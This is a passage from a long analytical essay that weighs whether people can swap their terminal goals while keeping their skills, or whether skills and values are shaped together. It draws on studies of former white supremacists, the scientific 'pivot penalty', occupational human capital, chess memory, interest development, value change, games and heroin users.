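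The ex-prisoners' success is weak evidence for the swappable-goal model because their terminal aims probably did not change. A man who still wants a united Ireland but no longer uses violence to get it has changed only his means, so he belongs in the top row of the table even if his daily life is now very different.

Comparing the two groups could also mislead a researcher in the opposite direction. Suppose two equally skilled organisers leave a paramilitary group, and one keeps his old political aim while the other rejects it completely. If the researcher counts how many active members each man talks out of violence, the first may do far better because members will agree to meet him. The second man's low count would look like the loss of skill that the co-shaped model predicts, even though it came from members' unwillingness to meet him. A fairer comparison would have both men speak to listeners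 who did not know which of them had kept his beliefs.

### Reactions that outlast the beliefs

Former extremists who have rejected their old beliefs may still react as if they held them. An identity residual is the set of thoughts, feelings and habits from a rejected identity that persist against the person's wishes. *Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) studied it through life-history interviews with 89 American former white supremacists, 68 men and 21 women, who had spent between three and 21 years in the movement. The interviews lasted from four to more than eight hours.

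| What the 89 formers described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving was substantially difficult | 74 | 83% |
| Urges to return to hate, or some kind of relapse | 62 | 70% |
| Hate as a form of addiction | 35 | 39% |

Some had only brief flashes of their old feelings. Teddy, a former racist skinhead, still got goose bumps when he saw a swastika in a war film. Others briefly behaved as they used to. Bonnie, who had recently left the movement, argued with a restaurant worker over a missing order, shouted a racial insult and gave a Nazi salute on her way out. She was ashamed afterwards. Jackson had left more than 15 years earlier and had become involved in civil rights activism. When he heard that his daughter was seeing a man of Latino descent, he shouted at her about bloodlines, and he took about half an hour to realise what he had done.

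Many former extremists learned to interrupt such reactions by talking to themselves. Darren, a truck driver, noticed that he began to make racist assumptions about a driver who cut him off. He would then remind himself that he was no longer that person and that the driver might just be having a bad day. Simi and colleagues describe the first reaction as automatic and emotional, and the correction as slower and deliberate.

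These accounts are evidence against a clean swap of goals. In the maze example, the program never drifts back towards the old exit once the programmer has moved it. Jackson did act on his new values in the end, but only after his old ones had led him to threaten his daughter. His outburst shows the kind of lingering pull that the co-shaped model predicts for the trial lawyer.

A defender of the swappable-goal model could reply that the goal of Jackson's planning had changed, since he condemned the outburst as soon as he thought about it. On this account, the outburst came from old stored responses that bypassed his planning. The reply is reasonable, and John Wentworth had already conceded that people mostly rely on stored answers. But it limits the model to what people do when they stop to think. A person whose considered goals have changed may still act on the old ones when tired, angry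 or surprised.

Simi and colleagues found their 89 participants largely through chains of referrals, so the percentages can't show how common such residuals are among formers in general. The participants described past events from memory. Some may have called their hatred an addiction because the word made them seem less responsible for it, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. The researchers didn't scan participants' brains or compare them with people who had left a peaceful but equally absorbing group. Fifteen participants said leaving was not that hard, so a fairly clean break may be possible for some people.

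Most of this evidence, such as the goose bumps, doesn't concern skills. The interviewers did not test whether anyone had become worse at organising or public speaking, and Bonnie could have kept every skill she had in the movement and still have shouted at the restaurant worker. The residual shows that an old aim can keep affecting people who have given it up, but not whether adopting a new aim damages their skills.

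Carter's experience comes closest to connecting the two. He had belonged to a paramilitary compound whose members read the Bible as support for white supremacy. He said he learned to hate in less than two years and needed nine to unlearn it. For years after he left, he could not open a Bible without seeing the old interpretation, so he stopped reading it. Finding support for a doctrine in a difficult text takes practice, and Carter had evidently become so good at it that he could not stop.

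Carter's habit resembles the chess engine's endgame table, which holds correct answers to a question its owner no longer wants answered. He had kept the ability but could not use it to reach a different reading. He could have been of limited use to an exit programme, by predicting how a member of his old group would understand a particular verse, but for several years he would have struggled to suggest another reading.

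## How much skill survives a change of occupation or research field?

Carter wanted something new from a text he had read for years, whereas most people who change careers take on different work to get what they always wanted, such as a decent income or interesting problems. They belong in the top right-hand cell of the aim-by-task table. A new aim can't explain a drop in their performance, so the drop gives an idea of how closely their skills depend on the task.

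We need to estimate how much skill people lose by changing fields before we can fairly attribute a loss to a new aim. The hypothetical chemist who joined a sect lost 20 points, including 8 from the unfamiliar work and 4 from the new aim. A historian who guessed that unfamiliar work accounted for only 2 points would attribute 10 to the new aim. The same mistake could be much larger for Aum's specialists, most of whom worked outside their own fields.

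### Measuring a change of direction

The largest study of such changes concerns scientists. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, a 2025 article in *Nature*, measured how far each new paper moved from its author's recent work, and called such a move a pivot. They counted how often the new paper cited each journal, did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years, and compared the two lists:

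pivot = 1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists of counts, and *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the two counts for each journal. |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in *a*, and |*b*| is the same for *b*. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A pivot of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means it cites none of them.

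Suppose that a chemist's recent papers cite only two journals, and that she could now write any of three new papers:

| | Chemistry journal | Physics journal | Biology journal | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three years | 40 | 30 | 0 | – |
| Paper A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Paper C | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

For paper B, *a* · *b* is (40 × 0) + (30 × 3) + (0 × 4) = 90. The two lengths are √(40² + 30²) = 50 and √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the pivot is 1 − 90/250 = 0.64. This is only slightly above 0.60, the median for 2020 papers unrelated to COVID-19.

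Three scientists who published on COVID-19 that year illustrate the scale. One had studied a coronavirus in camels and other kinds of virus in bats, and scored 0.18. Another, who had worked on vaccines for HIV and influenza, scored 0.51. A third, who had modelled urban crime, scored 0.95 for work on forecasting the spread of the virus. But the measure tracks what people read and cite, which is only a rough guide to the skills they use, so the crime modeller may have used much the same mathematics as before.

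### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the most-cited 5% in its field and year. They sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into 20 equal groups by size of pivot and found that the hit rate fell steadily from the smallest pivots to the largest.

| | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, all papers | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Hit rate compared with the same researcher's other work | 2.1 points higher | 1.8 points lower |
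| Average citation rank, where 50 is typical | 58 | 36 |

Some of this gap comes from differences between researchers who pivot and those who don't. If the best researchers tend to stay in one area, pivots will look worse than they are. Comparing each researcher's papers only with that researcher's other papers removes this problem, and the gap shrinks from 5.2 percentage points to 3.9. In two smaller samples, the same adjustment removed between a third and nearly half of the gap. Most researchers' work still does worse when they move further.

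A moderate drop in average quality can produce a threefold difference in hits, because small changes in the average have large effects at the extremes. If the quality of papers follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, hit rates of 7.4% and 2.2% imply averages only 0.57 standard deviations apart. When one researcher's own papers are compared, starting from the usual hit rate of 5%, the difference is about 0.38 standard deviations. This moderate loss comes from the biggest moves that scientists make.

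The pattern held in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to check. The ten exceptions contained only 0.18% of all papers. In several of them, journal references are a poor measure of what researchers read, because art historians rely on books and computer scientists rely on conference proceedings. Hill and colleagues also estimated that a scientist who enters an entirely new broad field is about 40% less likely to write a hit paper.

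### Reputation or ability?

A well-known chemist who writes about ecology has no following among ecologists, so her paper might get little attention even if it is as good as her others. Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025), an opinion piece by a scientist who had published outside their usual field, treats the finding as evidence that science is biased against people who explore.

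To test how much of the penalty comes from readers who don't know the researcher, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person in the same journal, where the readership is roughly the same. Moving from no pivot (0) to a full pivot (1) lowered the hit rate by 3.1 points, compared with 4.1 points across all of that person's papers in the sample. On this test, lack of reputation among new readers accounts for about a quarter of the penalty. The true share could be higher, because a broad journal has many sets of readers and the chemist's ecology paper may still reach people who don't know the chemist's work.

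An earlier version of the work, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), measured a patent's value by how the company's share price moved on the day it received the patent. By this measure, the patents that took inventors furthest from their previous work were worth 29% less than those that kept them closest to it. Reputation among fellow scientists can hardly explain this difference, since few investors know who is respected in a discipline.

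If reputation matters most, young researchers should suffer less from pivoting because they have little reputation to lose. The evidence conflicts. In one analysis of papers from 2010, the penalty was about a third larger for someone 20 years into a career than for a beginner. In another, limited to people who had published five papers in the previous three years, the penalty for a full pivot was 5.0 points for researchers in the first three years of their careers and 3.1 points for those with at least ten years' experience, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

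Doctoral applicants have even less reputation. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 applications to a large public university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to leave the subject of their last degree. A move of average distance lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a usual rate of 15%, after allowing for grades, test scores and similar factors. A letter from a referee in the new field may have removed about three-quarters of this penalty, though that estimate was not statistically significant on the main measure. Such a letter could reassure a committee both that the applicant knows the field and that someone in it vouches for them.

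The remaining penalty probably reflects missing knowledge, but it isn't clear which knowledge. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots tend to combine ideas in unusual ways and to lack the familiar combinations on which most successful papers rest. A newcomer might have a fresh idea without knowing which standard results it needs. But the penalty hardly shrank when the team compared papers that were similar in both respects, so these pivoters must have lacked something that counting citations doesn't capture, possibly tacit knowledge.

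Lower effort could also cause the penalty. The team counted every paper as the work of each coauthor, so some large pivots may be minor contributions, such as a statistician spending an afternoon advising a heart surgeon. The penalty persisted after the team controlled for funding, team size and new collaborators, but none of these measures effort.

### When events force a change

Scientists usually choose when to change research direction, but retractions partly get around this problem. When a journal withdraws a paper as unreliable, other scientists who were building on it may have to change direction through no fault of their own.

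Hill and colleagues found 13,455 retracted papers in their database. They compared 18,505 scientists who had cited one of these papers at least twice, but had not written it, with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot rose by 0.037 relative to the second group's, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

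These results are good evidence that retractions harmed people's later work, but weaker evidence that pivoting did the harm. If the whole effect came from the larger pivots, a full pivot would lower the hit rate by about 19 points, several times the figure from ordinary comparisons of a researcher's own papers. The team made the same calculation for 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited psychology findings that later failed to replicate, and got a fall of 112 points, which is impossible. The failed replications must have hurt these researchers in other ways too. For instance, some of what they had learned was false, and a few may have had to abandon half-finished projects.

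During the pandemic, scientists were drawn to a new subject rather than driven out of an old one. The median pivot for COVID-19 papers was 0.82, so many scientists moved a long way, and they had a very strong motive to do good work. Their papers appeared in better journals than average, but this advantage was smaller for scientists who had moved further. Low motivation is unlikely to explain that pattern. Haste is a better explanation, since researchers had months to learn a subject that would normally take years.

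The pandemic penalty was also less consistent across fields than the general one. Among 2020 papers on other subjects, larger pivots went with lower impact in 89.5% of fields, but among COVID-19 papers in only 59.5%. Some fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so chance probably explains part of the difference. Outsiders may also have less to catch up on when a subject is new to everyone.

### Is the loss permanent?

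The 2024 version of the study received one review from The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the reviewer admired the data and the breadth of the work but thought it didn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that changing preferences among journals or the timing of rewards might explain the penalty, and questioned measuring pivots by journal instead of by field.

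The penalty seems to depend little on sorting references by journal, because it remained when the team sorted them into 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals. Changing preferences among journals are harder to rule out as a cause of lower citations, but they can't explain the lower value of patents.

The more serious objection, if we want to know what happens to skill, is that the study may miss a recovery in the years after a move. The penalty was similar whether the team counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition of each paper doesn't explain it. But the team defined a pivot as a move away from an author's recent work. A physicist who takes up biology in 2010 and is still doing it in 2015 will have three years of biology papers behind her, so her next one will count as a small pivot. If it is highly cited, it will raise the average for people who stay in their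 field. The team also found a penalty when they compared papers with an author's entire earlier record, but her biology papers would gradually fill that record too.

So the study mostly measures how people do soon after a move. Dashun Wang, one of its leaders, similarly described changes of direction as difficult and costly "at least initially" in Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*.

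The doctoral students' later progress also suggests that much of the setback from changing subject is temporary. Xiang and colleagues found that students who had moved an average distance from their earlier subject were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than those who had stayed in theirs. But they published about as much and received about as many citations. They apparently needed longer to learn the new subject and then did comparable research. However, admissions committees had already rejected many applicants who were changing subject, so those who enrolled may have been unusually able.

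### The cost of a new occupation

Scientists are an unusual group, but economists have studied the same question in the wages of ordinary workers. They call useful knowledge and skill human capital. If it is general, workers who change jobs should keep it and earn as much as before, but their pay should fall if it is specific to the old job.

*Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (Kambourov and Manovskii, 2009) found that workers with five years' experience in an occupation earn 12% to 20% more, other things being equal. Years with the same employer or in the same industry made little further difference. A truck driver who moves from a brewery to a furniture company would therefore keep nearly all the value of his experience, but he would lose much of it if he stayed at the brewery and became a bookkeeper. If a driver lost all the value of five years' experience, his pay would fall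 by 11% to 17%.

That estimate treats every change of occupation alike, although a baker who becomes a pastry chef has much less to learn than one who becomes a surveyor. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, compared the tasks that people perform in each occupation, much as the pivot measure compares the journals that scientists cite. They found that skills were more portable than economists had believed, because different occupations share many tasks. They called such skill task-specific human capital and estimated that it accounts for up to 52% of a worker's wage growth. An earlier version (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2007) put its share of wage growth over ten years at no less than 40% for the most educated workers, 35% for the least educated and 25% for those in between.

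These percentages are shares of the growth in pay, not of total skill. Suppose a worker's pay rises from 100 to 150, and task-specific skill accounts for 52% of the increase, or 26. If she moves to an occupation that uses none of her old tasks, her pay falls to 124, or 83% of what it was. If the new occupation uses four-fifths of her task-specific skill, she loses only about 5 and keeps 97% of her pay.

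Even this overstates how much skill carries over, because an employer will pay something to a person who has learned nothing. Of the 50 that this worker gained through experience, she keeps 24 (48%) after the distant move and about 45 (90%) after the near one.

Most workers also choose their moves. Gathmann and Schönberg found that people tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and that they move to even more similar ones as they gain experience. People would presumably lose more from the moves they avoid than from the moves they make, so the average career changer's losses understate those of someone forced into a very different occupation.

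Workers who lose their jobs have less choice about what they do next. Poletaev and Robinson's *Human capital specificity* used surveys of displaced American workers from 1984 to 2000 and described each job by how much it demanded of four basic skills. Workers' wage losses depended more on whether the new job used a different mix of skills than on whether it was in a different occupation or industry. Those who changed their mix typically ended up in jobs that demanded much less skill, so part of their loss came from being unable to use skills they had.

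### What a chess master remembers

Wages and citations show that skill depends on the task, but experiments on chess players come closer to explaining why. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon let a master, a strong amateur and a beginner look at a chess position for about five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master correctly placed about 16 pieces at the first attempt and the beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did about as badly as the beginner.

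Chase and Simon argued that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one item. Years of play had taught him many of these groups, but a random board contained hardly any of them. He evidently didn't have an exceptional memory for objects on a board.

Fernand Gobet and Simon qualified this result in a 1996 review of similar experiments. They found that strong players usually do remember random positions slightly better than weak players, perhaps because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance. The advantage is much smaller than with real positions.

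The chess master still had his skill at remembering positions, but he could not use it on the random board. A change of task can therefore make someone perform like a beginner without damaging any ability, whereas the co-shaped model predicts that a change of aim damages the ability itself. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving people their old task again. The master recovers as soon as he sees a real position. If the task had been the only problem, a convert who returned to her old work soon after leaving it, and tried hard, would recover too.

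### Does training in one thing help with another?

Giovanni Sala and Gobet (2017) concluded in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that far transfer, in which training in one activity improves performance in a very different one, rarely occurs. They pooled experiments on chess lessons, which many parents and schools hope will teach children to think, as well as on music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The children's other abilities seemed to improve a little, but the benefit was smaller in better experiments, especially when the comparison group also did something new and interesting.

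Some psychologists think this is too pessimistic. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann (2022) re-examined experiments on music lessons that Sala and Gobet had pooled in a later analysis, and argued that a small benefit remained. Ordinary schooling provides stronger evidence. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies that followed people over time or used events such as changes in the school-leaving age, and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points. School lasts far longer than a course of chess lessons and covers many subjects. It also practises some of the abilities that IQ tests measure, so the gain may be only partly far transfer.

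Sala and Gobet's conclusion is compatible with people having general ability. Good chess players score above average on intelligence tests, most likely because clever children are more inclined to take up chess and stay with it. They had this ability before they trained, and it would have helped them in another career. This fits Benito, who managed housing, shipping and recruitment with little practice in any of them. A capable person can do many unfamiliar things decently, but not as well as someone with ten years' experience.

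The general part of a person's skill therefore seems to be mostly reasoning ability, broad education and widely used methods, such as statistics or clear writing. Long experience adds a great deal, including knowledge of what to look for and which problems are worth attempting, but most of what it adds is useful only in similar tasks. This supports Rohin Shah's view that much of human competence lies in whatever produces the shortlist of plans, and suggests that general search contributes less than John Wentworth's account might imply.

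These studies tested only new tasks, so they don't show that such skill depends on a particular aim. A chess master who wants his young daughter to win still sees the move that would beat her, and he uses the same store of patterns to avoid it without her noticing. His skill still works when he is trying to lose, though it would be useless on a board of randomly placed pieces.

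## Does becoming skilled at something change what a person wants?

The chess master who lets his daughter win uses his skill to lose for an afternoon. But he took years to acquire that skill, and by then he probably cared about things that meant nothing to him as a beginner, such as whether a win was elegant. The co-shaped model is most persuasive here. Learning to do something well seems to give people new things to want, and wanting those things leads them to learn more.

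### Children who came to choose subtraction

Bandura and Schunk (1981), in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, pointed out that most of the things people enjoy for their own sake interested them little at first. Young children, for example, have no natural urge to play the tuba or derive equations. To study how such interest might develop, they found 40 children, aged about eight on average, who were very poor at arithmetic and showed little interest in it. A third of the children could not solve any of 25 subtraction problems, and another third solved only one.

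The researchers randomly assigned the children to four groups. Three groups worked on their own through the same 42 pages of explanations and problems in 30-minute sessions. An experimenter suggested that the first group aim for six pages a session and that the second aim to finish all 42 pages by the end of the seventh session. The experimenter told the third group only to do as many pages as they could. The fourth group had no lessons. After four sessions, the children with the near-term goal had covered 74% of the material, compared with 55% for those with the distant goal and 53% for the third group.

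Two days later, each child spent 25 minutes alone with two stacks of paper. One had subtraction problems and the other had a task of matching symbols to digits. The children could do either, both or neither. About 90% of those who had worked towards the near-term goal did some subtraction, compared with about 40% of the rest.

Skill alone did not produce this interest. The children with a distant goal or no goal also learned a good deal of subtraction, but they chose to do no more of it than children who had received no lessons. Interest was unrelated to how well children had done in the lessons and weakly related to how capable they felt, with a correlation of 0.27. Near-term goals apparently worked by giving children frequent proof that they were improving.

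The experiment was small, and nobody knows how long the interest lasted. Afterwards the researchers gave every child near-term goals, which was fair but left no comparison group for a later test. The children may also have wanted the pleasure of succeeding, and chosen subtraction because it was the newest way to get it. One could apply Hume's errand test by checking whether they still chose subtraction once it was too easy to be proud of.

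### Does ability lead interest, or interest ability?

Longer studies follow achievement and interest from year to year and estimate how much each contributes to the other. Researchers often use a pair of equations called a cross-lagged model, which in simplified form is:

interest next year = *a* × interest now + *b* × achievement now

achievement next year = *c* × achievement now + *d* × interest now

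If *b* is positive, children who are good at maths become keener on it than less able children who started out equally keen. If *d* is positive, keen children improve more than equally able children who are less keen.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Achievement in Mathematics in Elementary School* found that among 1,478 Canadian children aged 7 to 10, achievement predicted later motivation, but motivation did not predict later achievement. Other studies have found influence in both directions. Vu's *there is no magic* summarises an analysis of 47 longitudinal school studies in which achievement affected motivation nearly twice as strongly as motivation affected achievement. *Testing the reciprocal effect between value of education* found that among 3,445 Korean pupils, valuing education and doing well at school each predicted the other in the classic version of the statistical model.

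The models are controversial. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Cracking Chicken-Egg Conundrums* that methodologists now argue for adding "random intercepts", which allow each child to have a different usual level of interest and achievement. Without them, a girl's high marks in maths may seem to have made her enthusiastic when both came from having parents who love the subject. The pattern also may not hold for adults. In a small study, *Longitudinal tests on the influence of achievement goals*, employees who expected to do well at their jobs did not become more interested in the work, but those who wanted to outdo others did.

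The psychologist Phillip Ackerman's theory of intellectual development allows skills and interests to influence each other. It builds on the psychologist Raymond Cattell's idea, quoted in *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*, that what people know this year depends on last year's reasoning ability and last year's interest. *Interest–Ability Profiles* (Hyland, Hoff and Rounds, 2022) explains that, in Ackerman's theory, interest determines which tasks a person attempts and ability determines how likely they are to succeed. Repeated success increases their knowledge and interest, so they try again, while repeated failure may make them lose interest and stop trying. Two equally bright sisters could therefore know very different things by the age of thirty if one of them slightly prefers engines to novels.

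Hyland and colleagues tested part of this theory with data from a 1960 survey of American high-school students. They sorted the students into eight groups by their interests and abilities, and found that each group knew most about the subjects that matched its strongest interests and abilities. In some subjects, groups with lower ability knew more than those with higher ability. But the students answered everything at about the same time, so we can't tell from the data whether the interest or the knowledge came first.

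Ackerman and Kanfer (2025), in *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, followed 910 students in the Atlanta area through four years of high school. Interests, personality and motivation predicted later achievement, but added less to the prediction once the researchers accounted for ability. Ackerman and Kanfer expect such traits to matter more when students can choose their courses. This could explain why motivation had so little effect in the Canadian study, since a seven-year-old who hates maths has to do much the same lessons as one who loves it.

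In an earlier article, *Adult Intelligence*, Ackerman (1996) argued that an adult's intellect consists largely of knowledge about particular subjects, and that a physicist may know very different things from a carpenter. If so, a person who adopts a new aim at forty has the knowledge they acquired through their old interests. All of it may be intact, but much of it may be irrelevant to the new aim.

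### Do occupations change people's values?

People in an occupation may hold values that suit it because learning the work changed their values, or because they chose the work for values they already held. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) looked for both effects by questioning the same people repeatedly.

| People | Period | Values at the start | Later change in the relevant values |
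|---|---|---|---|
| 39 police trainees in England | 9 months | More concern for conformity and power, and less for independence, than the British public | None detected |
| 131 psychology and 65 business students | 2 years | Psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power | None overall |
| 151 Polish migrants to Britain | 18 months | Mostly different from people in Poland, in the direction of British values | Overall closer to British values |

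All three groups already held values that suited their new lives. The first weeks of university could have produced the difference between the students, so the researchers also questioned 107 people 8 to 11 months before their courses began. These people were fairly sure they would study psychology or business, and the two groups already differed in the same way.

Only the migrants clearly changed, and not every change made them more like the British. When they arrived, they valued independence about as much as British people did, but 18 months later they valued it more than British people did. Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change when many parts of life change at once. Migration changes a person's language, home, friends and job, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of becoming skilled.

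The police trainees are a better test, and their results are modest evidence against the co-shaped model. In nine months they learned to make arrests and deal with confrontations, with no detectable change in the values that suit police work. But a sample of 39 could easily miss a small change, and the questionnaire asked about very general values, so a trainee who had come to care about taking an accurate witness statement would have had no way to record it.

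Attitudes may change more easily. Bardi and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which engineering students started with similar attitudes towards criminals to students of social science and art, but only the engineering students became more punitive during their studies. This is some evidence that engineering courses can help to create the outlook that Gambetta and Hertog associated with militant engineers, although favouring harsher punishment is very different from joining a violent movement.

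### Goods that outsiders can't judge

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described a more specific change than a general questionnaire could detect. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagined teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but wants sweets. The adult offers sweets for playing each week and extra sweets for winning. A child who plays only for sweets has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hoped the child would eventually play for what the game itself offers, such as the particular kinds of analysis and imagination it demands. A child who played for those reasons would defeat their own purpose by cheating.

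MacIntyre called sweets, money and fame external goods, because people can get them in many ways. An internal good is available only through a particular practice, such as chess or farming, or through one very like it. His account suggests an argument for the co-shaped model:

1. Some goods can be recognised only by people with experience of the practice.
2. To want one of these goods for its own sake, a person must be able to recognise it at least roughly.
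3. Some terminal aims are therefore open only to people who have begun to acquire the skill.
4. Much of an expert's skill consists of recognising these goods, so learning the skill and acquiring the aim are partly the same process.

The argument explains why a beginner can't simply decide to love a subtle endgame, but it doesn't show that an expert must keep loving one. A grandmaster who is sick of chess can presumably still tell good play from bad. MacIntyre accepted that a great violinist could be vicious and a great chess player mean-spirited, though he thought such people would deny themselves the internal goods.

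His account also leaves unclear why adults would study something they can't yet appreciate, such as classical music, when nobody is offering them sweets. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can work towards a value they only dimly grasp. A music student may motivate herself by thinking about her grade, but she would be disappointed if a good grade were all she got from the course. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she doesn't fully have yet. They draw partly on what she cares about now and partly on the appreciation she hopes to gain.

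A follower of Hume could reply that the student must have had an aim from the start, such as wanting to be a cultivated person, and that music is a means to it. Callard thinks this explanation leaves out what the student learns, because a value that followed from her old ones would not be new. Callard seems right about some students but not all. A man who takes the course only to impress his clients may learn to recognise a symphony very well, but he still wants nothing new.

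### New standards and unforeseen preferences

In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), Elijah Millgram offers a reason why human minds might work as Callard describes. Most animals live in one kind of niche and can evolve drives that suit it. Humans create new niches, such as tax law and heart surgery, and may occupy several in a lifetime. A newcomer to tax law couldn't know from inborn desires what counts as good work there. A creature that planned cleverly but couldn't change its goals would therefore cope badly, and people need to be able to learn from experience which standards to adopt.

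A newcomer usually can't work out why one of these standards matters until she has followed it for some time, so she has to accept many of them on trust. In the process she may come to care about a well-drafted clause that no client will ever read. This is a difficulty for defenders of the swappable-goal model, who could otherwise say that the standards are only instrumental aims that a lawyer adopts to earn a living. But Millgram's account also partly supports the model. He calls humans "serial" specialists because they can leave one niche and take on the standards of another, which they could hardly do if they could never give up their old standards.

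L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't always foresee what they will come to want. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person compares how much they would value each outcome. Someone deciding whether to have a first child, Paul's main example, can't do this. How much they would value being a parent depends partly on what it is like, which they can't know until they are one. Becoming a parent may also change the preferences by which they judge it.

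Asking existing parents is of limited help because their preferences have already changed. Paul makes the same point with imagined vampires, who all recommend becoming a vampire. Bostrom's prospective parent correctly predicts that they will come to value the child. This is consistent with Paul's argument, because a person can know that they will love their child without knowing what that will be like or which of their other aims will seem less important. Callard objects that people often grow into parenthood gradually, so the change need not depend on a single decision made without knowing what parenthood is like.

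Paul's argument concerns foresight and doesn't imply any loss of skill. Parenthood may be the most common way for people to acquire a new terminal aim and then return to the same job. If new aims badly damaged existing skills, we would expect many people to come back from parental leave unable to do their jobs. But a parent usually adds an aim and keeps most of the old ones, so parenthood is an easier test of whether skills survive than conversion is.

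### Goals that last an evening

People who play games change their goals much faster than parents or music students do. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), points out that friends can try wholeheartedly to beat one another at a board game and stop caring about winning once the game ends. He calls such goals disposable ends. Some players want to win for its own sake or for a prize, but others engage in what he calls striving play, adopting the goal of winning because they enjoy the struggle.

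Nguyen supports this with what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which players stretch across a mat of coloured spots until someone falls. The falls are the best part, but only if the players were really trying to stay up. They must therefore sincerely pursue a goal they don't ultimately care about.

Card games give an idea of how much skill survives such a change. In whist, players try to win tricks, while in hearts they mostly try to avoid tricks that contain hearts. Someone who plays both in one evening can use the same skill at remembering which cards have been played. Her habit of valuing aces will mislead her in hearts, as the chess engine's old judgements would under the pawn goal. An experienced player switches habits easily, though perhaps only because she has practised both.

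Disposable goals support the swappable-goal model only if they are terminal, meaning wanted for their own sake. They look terminal during the game, because a player absorbed in her next move isn't asking what winning is for. But Nguyen describes striving play as the reverse of ordinary life, because the player chooses an end for the sake of the means.

Hume's errand test suggests that the goal of winning is instrumental. If a striving player's opponent bursts into tears or the game becomes dull, she will usually stop trying to win, because winning no longer helps her have a good evening. In Wentworth's terms, her "outermost call" has stayed the same. Games are still better evidence than Benito's list of jobs, because they show that people can pursue an arbitrary goal with full ability and then drop it. But they share the list's main weakness, which is that no terminal aim has changed.

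Some of these goals are also harder to drop than they seemed. Nguyen describes "value capture", in which a simple score replaces a richer value. For example, a woman might start counting her steps to improve her health and end up walking round her kitchen at midnight, exhausted, to reach 10,000. Shard theory's explanation would be that each completed count rewarded her for caring about the number. She first wanted the step count as a means to better health, but practice seems to have made her want it for its own sake.

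### Could skills and values come apart later?

There is reasonably good evidence that skills help to cause values as people develop. Feeling more capable can make people more interested, and interest can direct what they learn next. But this doesn't mean that skills and values can't later be separated. A girl might learn the piano only because she wants to please her father, and still be able to play after falling out with him at twenty.

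MacIntyre's example supports the same distinction. The child learns chess for sweets, comes to love the game, and keeps every opening learned along the way, even once the sweets are no longer needed. A defender of the co-shaped model can reply that both children had come to care about something else, the game or the music. On this view, a skill survives the loss of its original motive only as long as the player still cares about the internal goods. The girl should then become less able to hear a clumsy phrase if music itself stops mattering to her.

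To test this, researchers could recruit professional musicians who have recently stopped caring about music but still play, pay them well to find the flaws in recordings, and compare them with equally experienced colleagues who still love the work. If the disillusioned musicians missed more flaws, the claim that skills and values are inseparable would be much stronger. If they did just as well, they would more likely have lost the drive to improve than the skill itself. Ackerman's theory makes that outcome plausible, because a violinist who no longer cares will attempt fewer difficult pieces, so she might play as well as ever this month but fall behind her colleagues over the next five years.

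## What happens to a person's abilities when a drug becomes the main aim?

People who become addicted to a drug seem to gain an aim that may come to fill most of their day. On the swappable-goal model, they should be able to use the skills they already have to get the drug. But addiction is a messier test than religious conversion because drugs act directly on the brain. If a carpenter who uses heroin starts making bad joints, he may have stopped caring about carpentry, or withdrawal may be making his hands shake.

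### A working day in Harlem

*Taking Care of Business*, a 1969 article by the anthropologist Edward Preble and John Casey, described lower-class heroin users in four New York neighbourhoods who worked all week at raising money and finding the drug. Heroin was expensive and of poor quality, so they had little time for anything else. Preble had known users in the city for years, some of them since they were in street gangs, and he disagreed with the many Americans who pictured them as passive people escaping from life. He and Casey thought that users had to be "alert, flexible, and resourceful", and that they found this life meaningful.

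*The Economic Behavior of Street Opiate Users* (Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues, 1983) reported on a larger study that Preble helped lead. Former heroin users recruited 201 people on the streets of East and Central Harlem, and interviewers asked them about their crimes, drugs and money on each of at least 33 days. Three-quarters of the participants were men, and over 60% had dropped out of high school.

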